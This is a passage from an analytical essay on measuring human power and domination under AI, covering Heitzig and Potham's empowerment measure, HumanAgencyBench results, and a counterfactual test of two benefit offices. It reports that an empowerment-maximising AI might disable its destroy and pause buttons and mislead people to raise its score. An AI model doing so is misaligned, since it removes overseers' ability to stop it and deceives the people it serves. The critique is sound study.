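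| Leaves the buttons unlabelled, so that the person has to guess | ½ | ½ | log₂ ½ = −1 bit |

An AI trying to increase W would therefore label the buttons. If the person pressed the right one only 90% of the time, the labels would still give them about 0.7 bits.

Heitzig and Potham also tested the idea in a simulated grid of rooms, where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

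When several people are involved, the AI adds up their power in a way that favours those who have least. It converts each person's W into −2^(−W) and adds the results, leaving out a final step that doesn't affect the ranking. Two people with 1 bit each, meaning a choice between two options, total −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI took away one person's choice and gave the other 1,024 options, the total would fall to −1 − 1/1024. It would stay below −1 however many options the second person gained, so no such gain could make up for the first person's loss.

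The measure captures how much people can do, and the combined score also reflects how unequally they share that ability. Neither measures whether anyone can check the AI. If an AI agent replaced the director in both benefit offices and never stopped a payment, a claimant in either office could choose between staying at home and moving in with a relative, and so would have 1 bit of power. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), makes this feature an axiom, under which a person's capability depends only on how likely each course of events is, given how the AI and everyone else actually behave. By that standard, a slave whose master never interfered could score as well as a free person.

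The 2025 paper contains what an evaluator would need for a stricter measure. Heitzig and Potham assume that people are cautious and expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't bound itself to avoid. They make this assumption because it encourages the AI to make binding commitments, but they use it only to predict what people will do. The power score itself uses the AI's actual plans.

An evaluator could also base the score on the worst case. In Office A, the worst the AI could do is stop the benefit, so the claimant's V for staying at home would fall to 0. That would leave only the option of moving in with the relative, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In Office B, the panel would restore the benefit, so the claimant would keep the full bit. This score would detect the unchecked power, but it would need a limit on what counts as the worst case, since almost anyone could do something terrible once.

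#### When more power for people means fewer checks

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their AI would do if it could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people could reach fewer goals if it were destroyed. If it estimated its usefulness to be high enough, it might disable the pause button too. In one numerical example from the 2026 paper, the AI keeps the pause button only if the chance that people will press it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

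A republican would find this alarming, yet the measure records an improvement. The AI removes people's final check on it *because* it is good for them, much as a master might refuse to free a slave who lived better on the estate.

The AI might also mislead people. In another example, two people can each cooperate or act selfishly, and each does better by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other. If both have accurate expectations, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the AI makes each of them wrongly expect selfishness, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The AI's score goes up, although it has misled them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these possibilities but say it isn't clear that they are undesirable, since they occur only when people's total power rises.

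*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a different loss of power, in which an AI gives a person advice. It measures what the person can still *guarantee*, which is closer to the republican concern than what they are likely to achieve. But it interprets Pettit's domination as a high "influence coefficient", and strong influence can still be checked. Patients may nearly always follow their doctor's advice, but they can get a second opinion, and a regulator can stop a bad doctor from practising.

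### How chatbots treat their users' agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether chatbots support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their own future through willful action. They chose six behaviours and used an AI model to write 500 user messages for each:

| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
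| **Ask clarifying questions** | A request with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| **Avoid value manipulation** | An unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| **Correct misinformation** | A long paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| **Defer important decisions** | A plea for the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
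| **Encourage learning** | A request for help with a problem, but not the answer | 33.5% |
| **Maintain social boundaries** | A proposal that the chatbot become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The chatbot replies once. A second AI model then scores the reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list. For example, a chatbot loses 7 points if it gives the answer to a student who asked only for guidance. Sturgeon and colleagues average the scores and convert them to percentages.

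A group of 468 people also assessed 900 of the replies. The AI grader agreed with their average rating better than individuals agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring about the grader, but people agreed little with one another about what supports agency. For instance, an experienced user may prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question.

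The current version of the benchmark covers 25 models. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, where they scored 25.1%. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while twelve older models scored under 10%. More advanced models have since come out, and the 2026 ImpactBench results suggest that leaving decisions to users is still a weakness.

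HumanAgencyBench comes closest to measuring how much people can do, since it tests whether a chatbot helps them think and decide for themselves. None of its questions concerns who controls the chatbot, though some of the results hint at that control. Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Whatever the reason, the newer models treated lonely users very differently. The benchmark detected this change, but an evaluator would need other evidence to learn whether anyone outside Anthropic could have prevented it.

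### Varying what the director wants

An evaluator can test for domination directly by keeping an institution unchanged, imagining that the power-holder wants different things, and working out what would happen to the people affected. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) uses a similar idea to measure power. It defines an agent's "menu" as the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing the preferences they report, and distinguishes an agent's freedom to affect their own outcome from their power over other people's outcomes.

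Office A's director can bring about either of two outcomes for each approved claimant, continuing the benefit or stopping it. Office B's director can usually bring about only one if the office's panel works. The test is also a practical way to approximate List's "rights set", the options that stay open to a person even if those in power change their minds.

The table applies the test to ten possible aims. **All the results are invented.** They assume that Office B's panel restores a wrongly stopped benefit before the rent is due, and that the director can publish new grounds for an override only if they apply to all claimants alike. A claimant "loses" if the director can take away an option and the claimant has no effective remedy.

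| What the director wants | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. To let every approved claim stand | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2. To cut spending, whoever suffers | Loses | Loses |
| 3. To silence claimants who criticise the office | Loses | Keeps |
| 4. To punish supporters of a rival party | Loses | Keeps |
| 5. To collect bribes | Loses | Keeps |
| 6. To settle a grudge against a former neighbour | Loses | Keeps |
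| 7. To make a nephew give up his benefit and get a job | Loses | Keeps |
| 8. To empty one block of flats for a developer | Loses | Keeps |
| 9. To have claimants beg and flatter | Loses | Keeps |
| 10. To override claims on a whim | Loses | Keeps |
| **Aims under which claimants lose an option** | **9 of 10** | **1 of 10** |

A director could cause some of these losses without stopping any payments. If the director threatened to cut off anyone who refused to pay a bribe, Office A's claimants would lose the option of keeping their benefit without paying one. In Office B the threat would be empty because the panel would reverse the override.

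Office B fails when its director wants to cut spending. Such a director doesn't care who loses money, so they could publish a new general ground, for example that anyone who misses one phone call loses their benefit, and the panel would have to uphold overrides that followed it. A general ground wouldn't help much with the other hostile aims, which target particular people or follow no rule. Letting an elected council or another outside body decide which grounds the office may publish might fix this failure.

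Both offices currently have a director with the first aim. An evaluator who looks only at how claimants have fared so far sees the results in that row, so the two offices get identical welfare scores.

The evaluator should then repeat the test for anyone else who could affect the claims. Both offices use the same AI system, and its supplier might be able to change the model to refuse every claim. If Office B's panel could reverse only the director's decisions, the supplier would have unchecked power in both offices.

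### What evidence the test needs

Most of the answers depend on facts that the evaluator can check now, even though no evaluator can install ten different directors and wait to see what they do.

Access rights show who can stop a payment. The office's organisation chart may list only the director, while the payments software also lets a database administrator and two of the supplier's engineers do it. The evaluator needs a list of every account with this permission and should test a few on a copy of the system, because settings don't always work as labelled.

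**Change logs** show who changed the model, the grounds for overrides or the permissions, and who approved each change. They help show whether people follow the rules. At xAI, someone bypassed the review process meant to protect Grok's instructions. The evaluator also has to find out who can edit the log. An empty log is good evidence that nobody has used a power, but it doesn't show whether anyone holds that power.

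The evaluator needs to see the contracts and rules that protect the review panel's members. If the director appoints them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, they may not dare to reverse a decision.

Trial appeals show whether a remedy works in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes the general point that a formal power to override someone isn't enough if nobody can really use it.

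The evaluator should match the trials to the hostile aims in the table. One invented claimant might have criticised the office in a newspaper, and another might support a rival party. Some claimants should be immigrants, in case the panel treats them differently.

A few trials won't be enough. If the panel decided 20 out of 20 cases correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it decided 60 out of 60 correctly, the upper limit would be about 5%.

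### Objections to the test

The results depend on which aims the evaluator chooses to list. Suppose an evaluator split the second of the ten aims into five, according to whether the director was cutting spending to please a minister, win a promotion, pay for a new building, lower taxes or embarrass a predecessor. Office B would then fail under 5 aims out of 14, although nothing about the office had changed. The evaluator could avoid this by weighting each aim by its probability, but that would bring back the problem with expected welfare, because Office A would look safe if its director were kind enough.

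Heitzig and Potham face the same difficulty. They suggest telling an AI to assume a small chance that it will become corrupt and start reducing people's power, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it. This assumption protects people less as the assumed chance gets smaller.

The best reply is that comparing the two offices doesn't require weights. Claimants in Office A lose an option under every aim where claimants in Office B lose one, and under eight others. So no choice of weights could rank Office A above Office B, however finely the evaluator divided the list. This works only when one institution's failures include all of the other's. If one office were vulnerable to bribery and another to political pressure, the evaluator could report both weaknesses but would have to weigh them against each other to rank the offices.

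The evaluator still has to consider probability when deciding which aims are realistic enough to include and how often a panel may fail before its remedy stops being effective. But the evaluator can measure the panel's error rate, and a kind director doesn't improve it.

Another objection is that a single number leaves out too much. Two institutions could both score 3 out of 10 even if one could make people homeless and the other could only refuse them parking permits. An index that averaged transparency and accountability could give a respectable score to a company that published everything but allowed no appeals. Kim and colleagues reply that simple numbers get attention, as when the Human Development Index got policymakers to look beyond income. They plan to publish separate figures for each relationship and a written report alongside the overall profiles. For the benefit offices, an evaluator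 could publish the whole table, say what claimants stand to lose in each row, and report the welfare scores and the cost of the panel separately.

Any published measure also gives people a reason to improve their score without improving anything else. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating HumanAgencyBench as a score to maximise. A chatbot could learn to ask a clarifying question every time, even when it didn't need the answer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could manipulate their measure by changing the list of goals. If the list counted sixteen sofa colours as separate goals, a person free to choose among them would have 4 bits of power, while someone free to choose only whether to keep their home would have 1 bit.

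The direct test is harder to game, because the simplest way to pass is to give someone else the power to reverse the director's decisions, which is what the test is meant to encourage. Office A could still appoint a panel of the director's friends, but unannounced trial appeals would probably expose them if the evaluator kept the cases secret and changed them every year. The office might also transfer the override to its software supplier and truthfully report that the director no longer had it. The evaluator should therefore start with the list of accounts that can stop a payment, regardless of who uses them.
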